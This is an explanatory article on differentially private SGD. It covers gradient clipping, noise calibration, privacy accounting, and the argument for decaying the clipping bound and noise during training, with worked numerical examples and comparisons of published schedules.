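# Fixed clipping bounds and constant noise in differentially private training

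## How DP-SGD clips gradients, adds noise and counts privacy

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD, trains a machine-learning model on sensitive records while limiting what anyone can learn from the model about a single record. As evidence of this risk, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, cite attacks that recovered training text from a large language model and training images from a classifier. Unlike ordinary training, DP-SGD limits how much one example can contribute to the model's update at each step, then adds enough random noise to hide a contribution of that size. The limit is called the clipping bound, C, and the noise is proportional to it.

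Most practitioners choose C and the noise level once and keep them for the whole run. Some researchers think this reduces accuracy late in training, when gradients have become small. Whether they are right depends largely on which settings affect the privacy guarantee, and C does not affect it.

### The guarantee

Differential privacy compares what a randomized algorithm does on two datasets that are identical except that one of them contains an extra record. Such datasets are neighbours. An algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every pair of neighbours D and D′ (in either order) and every set S of possible outputs,

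Pr(A(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · Pr(A(D′) ∈ S) + δ.

The pair (ε, δ) is the privacy budget. When ε is small, the algorithm produces nearly the same distribution of outputs with the record as without it, so someone who sees only the output can infer little about whether the record was included. At ε = 1, leaving δ aside, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as probable under one dataset as under the other. At ε = 8 the factor is almost 3,000. According to *How to DP-fy ML* (Ponomareva, Hazimeh and colleagues, 2023), simple database statistics usually have ε below 1, while deep learning usually has ε up to 10. The δ term allows for rare outcomes that exceed the ε limit, and a common rule of thumb keeps it below 1/N for a dataset of N records.

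This worst-case guarantee covers every pair of neighbours and holds against an adversary who knows the algorithm. It also holds in the threat model of *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016), where the adversary may control all the other records. The guarantee depends on what counts as a neighbour, a point central to *Beyond Membership* (2025). Under the add-or-remove definition above, changing one record adds or removes one contribution. If neighbours differ by swapping one record for another, the same algorithm has to hide a change up to twice as large.

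To hide a change you need to know how big it can get. The sensitivity of a quantity f is the largest value of ‖f(D) − f(D′)‖ over all neighbours. The Gaussian mechanism releases f(D) plus independent bell-curve noise on each coordinate, with standard deviation σ times the sensitivity. The textbook condition, valid for ε below 1, is

σ ≥ √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

For δ = 10⁻⁵ the square root comes to 4.84, so a single release with σ = 6 satisfies ε ≈ 0.81.

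*Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses a more geometric form of the same fact. Using one noisy release to tell two neighbours apart is, at worst, as easy as telling a standard normal distribution from a copy shifted by μ = 1/σ. When σ = 6, the two distributions are a sixth of a standard deviation apart and overlap almost entirely. The per-step privacy parameter is μ, and a larger μ means less privacy.

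### One training step

Ordinary stochastic gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly making small changes to its parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model is on an example. The gradient of that loss is a vector with one number per parameter, and it points in the direction that increases the loss fastest. At each step, the algorithm averages the gradients of a batch of examples and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction.

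DP-SGD, in the form Abadi and colleagues gave it, goes like this:

1. Include each of the N training examples in the batch independently with probability q, the sampling rate. The batch size is B = qN on average.
2. Compute the gradient gᵢ of each sampled example separately, before any averaging.
3. Clip each one: multiply gᵢ by min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖), which leaves short gradients alone and shrinks long ones to length C.
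4. Sum the clipped gradients and add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σC to every coordinate of the sum.
5. Divide by B, multiply by the learning rate η, and subtract the result from the parameters θ.

In one line:

θ_new = θ − η · (1/B) · ( Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + N(0, σ²C²I) ).

A toy model with two parameters and a clipping bound of C = 4 shows how clipping can distort the average gradient. One example has gradient (6, 8), of length 10, so clipping multiplies it by 4/10 to give (2.4, 3.2), of length 4. A second example has gradient (2, −1), of length about 2.2, which clipping leaves unchanged. Clipping therefore changes the sum of the two gradients from (8, 7) to (4.4, 2.2), which is shorter and points about 27 degrees above the horizontal instead of 41. The error is called clipping bias, and it arises because shortening some gradients and not others changes the direction of the average.

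Clipping gives the sum of the gradients a known sensitivity. A gradient's length has no limit known in advance, but once each gradient is clipped to a length of 4, adding or removing one example changes the sum by at most 4. This limit holds only if the gradients are clipped before they are averaged. Non-private training often clips too, but there it is usually enough to clip the average. Computing a separate gradient for each example takes much more computation. Bao and Bindschaedler (2025), in *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)*, put one pass over the data at 10 to 30 times the computation of ordinary training.

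### Three sizes for the same noise

The running example uses settings from Wei and Liu (2021), *Gradient Leakage Attack Resilient Deep Learning*. They train on MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, with C = 4, σ = 6, B = 600, T = 10,000 steps and δ = 10⁻⁵. This gives q = 600/60,000 = 0.01 and 100 passes over the data.

The size of the same random noise draw can be expressed in three ways. The noise multiplier σ is 6, a ratio without units. The noise on each coordinate of the summed gradient has standard deviation σC = 24, in the units of the gradient. Dividing the sum by 600 gives the average, where the standard deviation is 0.04 on each coordinate.

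Dividing the noise by the batch size B often causes confusion. A user of Opacus, the PyTorch library for private training, asked about it in *Why divide noise with batch size?*, and the reply was that averaging divides the gradients by B, so their noise must be divided by B too. De and colleagues write the noise on the average as σC/B, which agrees with Abadi and colleagues. Wei and Liu, however, add noise with standard deviation σC to the batch average. Read literally, that is a standard deviation of 24 per coordinate on a vector of length at most 4, or 600 times what the guarantee requires. Their baseline still reaches 96% accuracy on MNIST, so it seems more likely that the formula contains a notation error than that they trained with that much noise. Bao and Bindschaedler's formula has the same problem, and their pseudocode, also read literally, draws fresh noise for every example.

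How wasteful the noise looks depends on whether it is measured on the sum of the gradients or on their average. Wei and Liu remark that the constant noise can be much larger than C whenever σ exceeds 1. This is true of the noise added to the sum of the clipped gradients, but that sum contains hundreds of gradients. On the average, the noise per coordinate is σC/B, which here is C/100. Comparing per coordinate understates the noise, however, because every parameter gets its own draw and the length of the noise vector grows with the square root of the number of parameters. At 10,000 parameters, noise of 0.04 per coordinate has a length of about 4, which is the maximum length of the average clipped gradient.

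Papers differ in their names for the noise parameters as well as in their formulas. Abadi and colleagues call the ratio σ the "noise scale". Two years later, McMahan, Andrew and colleagues (2018), two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, used z for the ratio and σ for the full standard deviation in *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures*. Wei and Liu call the product of σ and the sensitivity the "noise variance", although it is a standard deviation. De and colleagues describe σ as the standard deviation, but their formula gives the standard deviation as σC/B. Readers can check which quantity a symbol represents by imagining that C doubles at the same ε. The standard deviation would have to double too, while the ratio would stay the same.

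Abadi and colleagues, and later Wei and Liu, clip each layer of the network to C separately, so the whole gradient can be longer than C. Under McMahan and colleagues' rule for combining groups, three layers that each have bound C and noise σC have a combined noise multiplier of σ/√3, about 3.5 when σ is 6. Wei and Liu's reported ε seems to be for a single multiplier of 6, so the running example treats the gradient as one vector with one bound.

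The standard guarantee covers the noisy sum, and dividing that sum by a constant that is public and the same for both neighbours reveals nothing new. But Wang and colleagues point out that some implementations divide by the number of examples actually drawn, or by Nq with N taken from the dataset, so the divisor changes when a record joins. The noise is then slightly narrower for one neighbour than for the other, and with enough coordinates an observer can measure the difference. Wang and colleagues' audits of four implementations on small datasets found more leakage than the standard guarantee allows.

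### Adding up ten thousand steps

Each step uses the data again and adds to the privacy loss. Composition describes how these losses accumulate, and a privacy accountant calculates the total ε for a chosen δ from σ, q and T.

The crudest privacy accountant adds up the ε of every step. In the running example, one step on the full dataset would have ε ≈ 0.81, as computed above. But each record has only a q = 0.01 chance of being in the batch, and an adversary does not know which batches include it. This reduces the step's ε to ln(1 + q(e^0.81 − 1)), or about 0.0123. Over ten thousand steps the total is 123, which is too large to be a useful privacy guarantee.

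The sum is so bad because it assumes the worst at every step. The privacy loss of an output is the logarithm of how much more probable that output is under one neighbour than under the other. It is itself random, since the noise is, and it will not come out badly ten thousand times in a row. Abadi and colleagues built their moments accountant on this. For a range of values λ it bounds

α(λ) = ln E(e^(λ · privacy loss))

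at each step. These quantities add across steps, and at the end the accountant converts the total into a guarantee by taking δ as the smallest value of e^(α(λ) − λε) over λ. Wei and Liu ran five accountants on the running example:

| Accounting method | Total ε |
|---|---|
| Basic composition | 123.354 |
| Advanced composition | 7.450 |
| Optimal composition | 6.740 |
| zCDP | 1.159 |
| Moments accountant | 0.823 |

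It is the same training run and the same noise in every row. Only the quality of the upper bound differs.

The zCDP row (zero-concentrated differential privacy, a related way of tracking the loss) is simple enough to check by hand. Wei and Liu's formula first adds up q²/σ² over the steps, which gives ρ = 10,000 × 0.0001/36 = 1/36. Then

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ · ln(1/δ)) = 0.028 + 1.131 = 1.159.

(The steps need not be equal for a sum like this to work, a freedom that preset schedules of σ rely on.)

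The moments accountant has no such closed form, but Abadi and colleagues proved that its ε grows roughly as q√(T · ln(1/δ))/σ. In their results with q = 0.01 and σ = 4, ε is 1.26 after 100 passes over the data and 2.55 after 400, so quadrupling the number of steps roughly doubles ε, as the formula predicts. Scaling the 1.26 to σ = 6 gives 0.84, close to Wei and Liu's 0.823.

*Beyond Membership* describes a move to numerical accounting methods that work with the whole distribution of the privacy loss, because the earlier bounds were not always tight. All of these methods make assumptions about how training is run. The usual analysis assumes that each example is independently included in a batch at random, but many implementations shuffle the data and split it into equal batches, for which McMahan and colleagues knew of no tight analysis in 2018. Abadi and colleagues also fixed the number of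 steps and the privacy settings in advance, since choosing them during training can invalidate the privacy accounting. De and colleagues note that the resulting guarantee covers every intermediate model as well as the final one.

### Why C drops out

None of the calculations above used C = 4. Take the noisy sum of a step and divide it by C. Every clipped gradient now has length at most 1, and the noise has standard deviation σ. Anyone who knows C can undo the division, so the rescaled sum reveals exactly as much as the original. An accountant therefore only ever has to analyse the case C = 1. For the moments accountant this means comparing the distribution N(0, σ²), for the dataset without the record, with the mixture

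(1 − q) · N(0, σ²) + q · N(1, σ²)

for the dataset with it. The record is usually absent from the batch, and when it is present it shifts the result by at most one unit.

C = 4 and C = 0.04 both give ε = 0.823 as long as σ stays at 6. The noise on the sum falls from 24 to 0.24, but the largest contribution it has to mask also falls by a factor of a hundred. Lowering C from 4 to 2 while leaving the noise standard deviation at 24 would instead raise σ to 12 and cut ε roughly in half. Claims about "reducing the noise" or "reducing the bound" are therefore hard to evaluate without knowing whether σ also changed.

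The calculator described in TensorFlow's *Measure Privacy* takes the noise multiplier, the number of steps and the fraction of the data used per step, but not C. Users usually choose a privacy budget first and calculate the noise multiplier from it. In *Automatic Clipping*, Bu, Wang and colleagues (2022) write the accountant as an equation for ε in terms of σ, q, T and δ, which a user solves for σ after choosing a budget. They add that no such equation exists for C, so people have to tune it by trial. In the sample code of JAX Privacy's *JAX & Flax API*, a calibration routine finds the multiplier from the target ε and δ, the batch size, the number of updates and the dataset size, and the clipping bound is set by hand to 1.0 afterwards.

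Each value of C tried on the private data leaks a little information, and Bu and colleagues observe that most published experiments don't count this leakage. The argument holds only if C is the same for both neighbouring datasets, so it fails if the algorithm computes C from the private gradients during training.

C still affects accuracy. Abadi and colleagues explain that a bound that is too small distorts the average gradient, while a large one adds more noise. They noted that C and σ could vary from step to step but held both constant in their reported results, and constant values became the norm. Wei and Liu list the TensorFlow and PyTorch privacy libraries among the tools that follow this practice. Ten years later, the experiments in *Spectral Gradient Orthogonalization Improves Differentially Private Training at Scale* (2026) still use C = 1.0 and one σ per run, such as σ = 0.85 over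 9,750 steps at ε = 4.

The privacy accounting does not use the gradients' actual lengths either. If every per-example gradient in the running example had shrunk to a length of 0.5 by the last thousand steps, DP-SGD would clip none of them, the noise on the sum would still be 24 per coordinate, and the reported ε would still be 0.823.

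## The argument that constant noise is wasted late in training

In those last thousand steps, every per-example gradient has shrunk to a length of 0.5, but the clipping bound is still 4. If the trainer had planned from the start to lower C to 0.5 for these steps and keep σ at 6, clipping would still leave every gradient unchanged, so their sum would be the same. The noise on each coordinate of that sum would fall from 24 to 3 while ε stayed at 0.823, so seven-eighths of the noise in those steps did not improve the reported guarantee.

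Critics of constant noise think that most DP-SGD runs end up in roughly this position.

### From short gradients to wasted noise

Wei and Liu's argument has three steps. First, most per-example gradients are shorter than C near the end of training, so C is a loose estimate of how much one example can change the result, but DP-SGD still uses it as the sensitivity. Second, a fixed C and a fixed σ make the noise constant, and it can be much larger than C whenever σ is above 1. Third, noise of that size lowers accuracy and slows convergence without adding privacy, because the accumulated ε depends on σ and not on C.

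Other researchers have since repeated the argument in new settings. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Securing Distributed SGD against Gradient Leakage Threats*, apply it to federated learning, where many clients train a shared model without sharing their data. They expect gradients to shrink because of how gradient descent works, and they consider the noise excessive in most rounds, especially the later ones. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dyn-D2P*, make the same case for networks of computers with no central server. They add that clipping has no effect once every gradient is shorter than the bound. *PAC-DP* (2026) argues against starting with a small bound, because early gradients are longer and clipping them that much would cause bias. All of these arguments assume that gradients are short late in training, which can only be confirmed by measuring them.

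The first step uses "sensitivity" loosely. Sensitivity is a maximum over all neighbouring datasets, so it also covers records that nobody has collected. Even if every image in the current data gives a gradient of length 0.5, a mislabelled image could give one of length 50, which DP-SGD would clip to 4, so the sensitivity would be 4. *When to spend privacy* (Biccari and Song, 2026) defines the exact sensitivity as a maximum over all neighbouring datasets, all batches and all values of the model's parameters, and treats the figure from the clipping bound as an upper limit on it. If the exact sensitivity is below that limit, DP-SGD adds more noise than it needs at a given σ, while the accounting still assigns the step a privacy loss of 1/(2σ²).

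For a neural network, the claim that "C overstates the sensitivity" is hard to defend as written, because it is hard to show that no possible record could produce a long gradient. Wei and Liu don't need this claim for their argument. In the opening example, clipping at 0.5 makes the sensitivity 0.5 whatever the records contain, so the critics only have to show that a lower bound late in training would have distorted few gradients.

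Their third step is correct about the accounting. *When Gradient Clipping Becomes a Control Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2026) proves that C can change at every step without affecting (ε, δ), if σ, q and T stay the same and each new C depends only on earlier noisy outputs. An oversized bound also reduces accuracy. In Wei and Liu's MNIST runs, accuracy fell from 96% at C = 4 to 88% at C = 32, with the same σ and number of steps. The claim that the surplus noise protects nobody is less certain. If the true sensitivity were one-eighth of the limit, the exact privacy loss of a step would be 1/64 of the reported loss by Biccari and Song's formula. The accounting leaves out this protection, and its practical value is a separate dispute.

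The critics object to the timing of the noise as well as its amount. Wei and Liu argue that early gradients reveal more about the training examples to an attacker who intercepts them, so they favor more noise at the beginning of training and less at the end. Zhu and colleagues add that early gradients are long enough to remain useful under heavy noise, which may even help the model leave a saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss could still go down.

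### What the noise is larger than

The second step is the weakest as Wei and Liu state it. That σC exceeds C whenever σ exceeds 1 is simple arithmetic. It is as true at the first step as at the last, so it can't explain why constant noise should be a problem late in training in particular. A noise multiplier above 1 is also just what hides a single record in the sum, whereas the model moves by the average, where the running example's noise is only 0.04 per coordinate. (The comparison is fairer for Zhu and colleagues' algorithm. There each computer draws one example per step, so there is no batch size to divide by.)

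The noise-to-gradient ratio does change during training. On the average gradient, the noise vector has a length of about

√d · σC/B,

where d is the number of parameters. With 10,000 parameters this is the length of 4 found earlier. If the average gradient has length 2, the ratio is 2. If the average gradient has shrunk to 0.1, the ratio is 40.

The same expression can be used to correct the second step. When √d · σ is greater than B, the noise vector is longer than C, and therefore longer than any average of clipped gradients can be. In the running example the two sides are equal, since 100 × 6 = 600. With a million parameters and the same settings, the noise vector would have length 40, ten times C. So Wei and Liu's conclusion holds for large models trained with moderate batches, though it depends little on whether σ is above 1.

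Du, Li and colleagues (2022) base their argument on this ratio in *Dynamic Differential-Privacy Preserving SGD*. They say that the gradient tends to zero in ordinary training, so the ratio keeps rising if the noise stays constant. They expect this to make the updates unstable.

The convergence theorems behind this usually concern the gradient averaged over all the data. That average can vanish while individual gradients stay large, because gradients pointing in different directions cancel. A rising ratio is therefore not evidence that per-example gradients have fallen below C, and someone could accept Du and colleagues' premise but reject Wei and Liu's first step. The prediction that the ratio rises without limit also holds only if the average gradient goes to zero, which constant noise may prevent. In Du and colleagues' MNIST run at ε = 0.4, gradient lengths under DP-SGD increased for part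 of the training.

A ratio of 40 overstates the harm, because the noise spreads over 10,000 directions and only one of them is the direction of the gradient. Along that direction the noise has a standard deviation of 0.04, against a gradient of 0.1, so the update goes the right way along the gradient more than 99% of the time. Nearly all of the noise moves the parameters perpendicular to the gradient. How much harm this does, and therefore where training stalls, depends on how sharply the loss curves in those other directions.

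### Where progress stops

Suppose that the loss L is Q-smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most Q times the distance the parameters move. Then for any step from θ to θ′,

L(θ′) ≤ L(θ) + ∇L(θ) · (θ′ − θ) + (Q/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖².

The middle term on the right is the change you would predict from the slope at θ. The last term is the most that curvature can add to that change.

Now suppose that no per-example gradient exceeds C, and that the batch average equals the gradient over the whole dataset. One step of DP-SGD then moves the parameters by −η(∇L + z), where z is noise with standard deviation σC/B on each coordinate. The noise is zero on average, so it drops out of the slope term. It does not drop out of the squared term, because the expected value of ‖z‖² is dσ²C²/B². Hence

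E[L(θ′)] ≤ L(θ) − η(1 − Qη/2) ‖∇L‖² + (Qη²/2) · dσ²C²/B².

The term with the minus sign is the gain from following the gradient, and it shrinks with the square of the gradient's length. The last term is the cost of the noise, which is the same at every step. If Qη is small, the two balance when

‖∇L‖² ≈ (Qη/2) · dσ²C²/B².

This is the noise floor. Below it, the inequality no longer guarantees any expected progress.

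With Q = 1, η = 0.1 and 10,000 parameters, dσ²C²/B² is 16 in the running example. The floor is 0.05 × 16 = 0.8, which is an average gradient of length 0.89. For four gradient lengths, the inequality gives the following:

| Length of average gradient | Noise-to-gradient ratio | Gain per step | Cost of noise per step | Net expected decrease in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0.380 | 0.080 | 0.300 |
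| 1 | 4 | 0.095 | 0.080 | 0.015 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 0.024 | 0.080 | −0.056 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.001 | 0.080 | −0.079 |

The noise cancels about a fifth of the gain at length 2, which is tolerable, but more than four-fifths at length 1. It cancels the same amount of progress throughout, while the gain before noise keeps shrinking.

The table also shows that the ratio of noise to gradient eventually stops rising. At the floor it is √(2/(Qη)), or about 4.5 here, and the run would hover around that value on a loss with this curvature in every direction. It would hardly ever reach a gradient of length 0.1, where the ratio is 40. The noise harms training by keeping the gradient from shrinking further.

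If C is reduced tenfold to 0.4 and σ stays the same, the noise adds only 0.0008 to the loss per step, a hundredth of what it added before. The floor on the squared gradient length falls to 0.008, which corresponds to a gradient length of 0.09. At a gradient length of 0.1, the loss now falls by about 0.00015 per step, whereas before it was rising. ε is unchanged.

The derivation assumes no clipping, but that assumption fails at the old floor, where the average gradient has length 0.89. An average can't be longer than the longest vector in it, so some per-example gradients must be longer than the clipping bound of 0.4, and DP-SGD would clip them. The run therefore has to pass through a period of clipping bias before the lower floor applies.

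Du and colleagues' bound on the average squared gradient has a separate term for this bias. The term contains the probability that an example's gradient is longer than C, multiplied by the maximum gradient length. Once C exceeds the length of every gradient, the term is zero, and raising C further only adds noise. This is probably the best theoretical statement of the critics' complaint, and it doesn't depend on whether σ is above 1.

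What the floor does not show is that C has to change during training. A bound of 0.4 from the very first step would lead to the same floor, and so would a sufficiently low learning rate at the end, since η appears in the formula too. To favour a bound that starts high, you need some cost of starting low. Monzio Compagnoni, Stanghellini and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Methods Are Preferable in High Privacy Settings*, supply one. They analyse DP-SGD as a continuous-time random process, and in the phase when every gradient is longer than C they find that the speed of convergence is proportional to C. At the same learning rate, a bound ten times smaller makes this phase ten times slower. (A higher learning rate can make up for that, and defenders of a small fixed bound say so.)

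### Checking the floor against other work

Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues also derive a floor for the phase without clipping, under a further condition on the shape of the loss. The loss settles at a level proportional to

ηdQ · (σ²C²/B² + s²/B),

where s measures how much a single example's gradient varies on each coordinate. The first part is the privacy noise, with the same factors as above. The second is ordinary sampling noise, which comes from using a batch in place of the full dataset. On a quadratic function, the losses they measured matched the theory. For logistic regression on film reviews and on StackOverflow posts, the final loss grew with 1/ε² as predicted. These tests varied ε, and through it σ. They are good evidence that the floor grows with σ², and only indirect evidence about C, which enters the privacy part of the formula through the product σC.

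Training for longer at a fixed ε raises the floor on the squared gradient, because more steps require more noise. Under the growth rate that Abadi and colleagues proved, doubling the number of steps requires a σ about 1.4 times as large. In the running example, σ would rise from 6 to about 8.5, and the floor would rise from 0.8 to 1.6. Larger batches don't lower the floor in this approximation either, since a higher sampling rate requires a proportionally larger σ, which leaves σ/B unchanged.

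Du and colleagues' theorem gives a much lower floor. Their proof starts from the same smoothness inequality, but the noise term as printed lacks the factor d, even though their noise has one component per parameter. In the running example, this omission would turn 0.8 into 0.00008 and make the problem look negligible. Zhu and colleagues' theorem, which extends the analysis to networks of computers, includes the factor.

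The derivation ignored sampling noise, which is small compared with the privacy noise in the running example. If no gradient is longer than C, the sampling noise on the average has an expected squared length of at most C²/B, or 0.027, compared with 16 for the privacy noise. The privacy noise is larger by a factor of at least dσ²/B, which is 600 here and does not depend on C. With 10,000 parameters, σ = 1 and batches of 10,000, dσ²/B would be 1 and sampling noise could set as high a floor as privacy noise does, in which case lowering C would help much less.

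The treatment of curvature matters more. The smoothness inequality assumes the worst curvature, Q, in all d directions at once. *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data* (2024) has a more precise version, which uses a second-order expansion of the loss. When the noise is equal on every coordinate, its expression for the cost of the noise becomes

(η²/2) · tr(H) · σ²C²/B²,

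where H is the matrix of second derivatives and tr(H), its trace, adds up the curvature over all directions. If every direction has curvature Q, then tr(H) = dQ and the cost is the same as before. But if only 100 of the 10,000 directions have curvature 1 and the others are flat, the floor drops from 0.8 to 0.008. That is as much as a tenfold cut in C achieved above. Neural networks are generally thought to be closer to the second case, with strong curvature in a small share of directions, so the floor of 0.89 is likely to be too pessimistic for a real model of this size. It would still scale with C², so the critics' point survives, but the noise would start to matter at much shorter gradients.

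The formula also applies only to plain DP-SGD with a constant learning rate. For a variant that keeps only the sign of each noisy coordinate, Monzio Compagnoni and colleagues derive a floor that, when privacy noise dominates, grows linearly with σC/B rather than quadratically. A smaller clipping bound still lowers that floor, but by less.

### Late noise has less time to fade

Biccari and Song's analysis gives another reason to care about late noise, one that does not depend on gradients getting shorter. Later updates can partly undo the noise added at earlier steps, but no updates follow the last step to undo its noise. Biccari and Song prove that any increase in the last step's noise variance causes a proportional increase in the expected squared distance between the final private model and the model that the same training would have produced without noise.

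On a bowl-shaped loss with curvature 1 in every direction, for example, each update at a learning rate of 0.1 shrinks the displacement caused by earlier noise by 10%. After 22 more updates, only about 1% of its squared length is left. In a run of 10,000 steps, the last 22 therefore cause about 99% of the squared displacement in the final model. On such a loss, someone who could reduce the noise in only a few dozen steps should choose the final ones.

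In a flat direction, nothing shrinks the displacement that noise causes, so noise from the first step moves the final model as far as noise from the last. But this displacement doesn't raise the loss, at least while the direction stays flat, so distance from the noiseless model is an imperfect measure of harm. Biccari and Song call it a surrogate and note that minimizing it is generally not the same as minimizing the loss or maximizing accuracy.

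## Lowering the bound and the noise on a preset schedule

The noise standard deviation is σC, so a trainer who wants less noise late in training can lower C, σ or both. If the trainer in the running example lowers C from 4 to 2 for the second half of training, the noise on each coordinate falls from 24 to 12 and ε stays at 0.823, but DP-SGD clips more gradients. Lowering σ from 6 to 3 for the second half also reduces the noise to 12, without clipping more gradients. But each of those steps then uses four times as much of the privacy budget, and under the zCDP formula the total ε rises from 1.16 to 1.86. To keep the total unchanged, the trainer has to make the early steps noisier.

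A preset schedule fixes every value of C and σ before training begins. Because these values don't depend on the private data, the privacy guarantee holds even if an adversary knows the whole schedule.

### Borrowing from the learning rate

The idea goes back at least to Yu, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Differentially Private Model Publishing for Deep Learning*. They kept C constant and lowered σ. Their reasoning was that a model close to a good solution needs less noise to get closer still, just as practitioners often reduce the learning rate as training goes on. Since they planned to publish only the final model, they cared little about how much any single step revealed. They proposed four rules, where t counts passes over the data and k sets the speed of decay:

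- Time-based: σ_t = σ₀ / (1 + kt)
- Exponential: σ_t = σ₀ · e^(−kt)
- Step: σ_t = σ₀ · k^⌊t/period⌋, with k below 1, so that σ drops once per period
- Polynomial: σ_t = (σ₀ − σ_end) · (1 − t/period)^k + σ_end, which is a straight line when k = 1

For trainers who have some public data of the same kind, Yu and colleagues also suggested lowering σ whenever accuracy on that data stops improving.

The comparison with the learning rate is loose. A lower learning rate shrinks both the gradient and the noise, while a lower σ shrinks only the noise. Lowering C shrinks only the noise if every per-example gradient is shorter than the new bound. If every per-example gradient is longer than the old bound, lowering C shrinks the clipped gradients and the noise by the same factor, which in plain DP-SGD is the same as lowering the learning rate. A decaying C therefore has an effect beyond that of a decaying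 learning rate only if a fair share of the gradients are short.

Wei and Liu applied decay to C. Their linear rule is C_t = C₀(1 − γt) and their exponential rule is C_t = C₀e^(−γt), where t now counts steps. In their cyclic rule, adapted from cyclic learning rates, C falls and rises in a triangular wave whose peaks get lower with each cycle. They use the same three rules for σ. Their experiments on C used a linear decay from C₀ to C₀/2. In the running example, C would fall from 4 to 2 over 10,000 steps, with γ = 0.00005.

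Du and colleagues lower C and σ together. They write the second change as growth in the per-step privacy parameter μ = 1/σ:

C_t = C₀ · ρ_c^(−t/T)

μ_t = μ₀ · ρ_μ^(t/T)

Here C falls by a factor of ρ_c over the whole run, and μ grows by a factor of ρ_μ. (Neither factor is related to the ρ of zCDP.) The noise standard deviation is C_t/μ_t, so it falls by a factor of ρ_c · ρ_μ. Du and colleagues tried values from 1.25 to 10 for each factor. The trainer chooses C₀, ρ_c and ρ_μ, but μ₀ must be calculated from the privacy budget, which requires a way to add up the privacy loss of steps that are not equally private.

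### What unequal steps cost

Privacy losses add under zCDP. With shuffled batches, each record appears once per pass over the data, so Yu and colleagues bound each pass's loss by 1/(2σ²), using the smallest σ in that pass, and sum over the passes. This works for any schedule, but it ignores the adversary's uncertainty about which batch contains a record. For the running example with constant σ = 6, the sum is 100/72 = 1.39, which converts to ε ≈ 9.4. The moments accountant gives ε = 0.823 for the same σ when batches are drawn at random.

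Du and colleagues account for random sampling with a formula that also allows unequal steps:

μ_tot = q · √( Σ (exp(μ_t²) − 1) )

It extends a central limit theorem for privacy. Over many steps, the sum of the small privacy losses approximately follows a bell curve, so the whole run reveals about as much as a single Gaussian release with parameter μ_tot. When μ_t is small, exp(μ_t²) − 1 is close to μ_t², so each step uses privacy budget roughly in proportion to 1/σ².

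With q = 0.01, T = 10,000 and constant σ = 6, each step contributes exp(1/36) − 1 = 0.02817. The sum over all steps is 281.7, and multiplying its square root, 16.78, by q gives a μ_tot of about 0.168.

Suppose the trainer raises σ to 9 for the first 5,000 steps. Each of these steps contributes 0.01242, or 62.1 in total, which leaves 219.6 for the second half, or 0.0439 per step. Solving exp(1/σ²) − 1 = 0.0439 gives σ ≈ 4.8. Compared with constant noise, σ is 50% higher in the first half and 20% lower in the second.

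This trade-off gets worse the further σ is lowered in the second half of training. Even if the trainer skipped the first half and saved that half's entire privacy budget, σ in the second half could fall only to about 4.3. The privacy accounting sets no such limit on lowering C, although clipping bias eventually makes lowering it further unattractive.

For a smooth schedule, Du and colleagues find μ₀ by binary search. If μ doubles over the run (ρ_μ = 2), σ must fall from about 8.8 to about 4.4 to keep μ_tot at 0.168. If C also falls from 4 to 2, the noise standard deviation falls from about 35 to about 9, compared with 24 throughout under constant settings.

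The formula is an approximation, and Du and colleagues acknowledge that it can understate the privacy cost. To convert μ_tot to ε, they solve

δ = Φ(−ε/μ_tot + μ_tot/2) − e^ε · Φ(−ε/μ_tot − μ_tot/2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For μ_tot = 0.168 and δ = 10⁻⁵, this gives ε ≈ 0.60, well below the moments accountant's 0.823 for the same run. The moments accountant is an upper bound and can be loose, so the gap is not all error in the approximation. Du and colleagues compared their formula with a different upper bound, based on Rényi differential privacy, and concluded that the true cost lies between the two. They considered the difference small, especially at strict privacy budgets.

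A central limit theorem approximation works best when many steps each contribute a little, so it is probably least reliable for steep schedules, in which a few late steps account for most of the privacy loss. It seems safer to use the formula to design a schedule and then calculate the reported ε with an accountant that gives a proven upper bound.

### Dividing the noise among the steps

Suppose that someone has already chosen the sequence C_t. How should the noise vary? Du and colleagues answer this by minimizing the noise term in their convergence bound at a fixed privacy budget. Write s_t for the noise standard deviation at step t. Apart from constants, the term is

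Σ s_t² · Σ (C_t²/s_t²).

The first sum is the total noise variance. The second is the total privacy loss, since C_t/s_t is μ_t. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, their product is at least (Σ C_t)², with equality when s_t is proportional to √C_t.

So if C falls to a quarter of its starting value, the noise standard deviation s_t should fall by half, and the noise multiplier σ = s_t/C_t should double. Under the growing-μ rule, however, σ falls as C falls. Du and colleagues present the √C_t result as support for varying μ over time, but for a decaying C it implies that μ should shrink rather than grow.

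The running example shows how large the disagreement is. The five schedules below all have μ_tot ≈ 0.168. In the schedules that change C, it drops from 4 to 1 halfway through.

| Schedule | σ, first and second half | Noise standard deviation, first and second half | Average noise variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant C and σ | 6, 6 | 24, 24 | 576 |
| Lower C only | 6, 6 | 24, 6 | 306 |
| Lower σ only | 9, 4.8 | 36, 19.3 | 834 |
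| Lower both | 9, 4.8 | 36, 4.8 | 660 |
| Lower C, noise proportional to √C | 4.7, 9.5 | 19, 9.5 | 225 |

Lowering σ late in training produces a higher average noise variance over the whole run than constant settings do, even when C is lowered too. But it gives the least noise at the end, with a standard deviation of 4.8 compared with 9.5 under the √C_t rule.

Which schedule is better depends on how much of the early noise remains in the final model. Du and colleagues minimize a bound on the average squared gradient over all steps, which counts noise at step 1 as heavily as noise at step 10,000. Biccari and Song's analysis suggests that this equal weighting is wrong wherever the loss curves enough for later updates to undo early noise. People also publish the last model, not an average over the run, so Hong, Wang and Zhou (2021) judge schedules by the final model's loss and report that dynamic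 policies can improve it.

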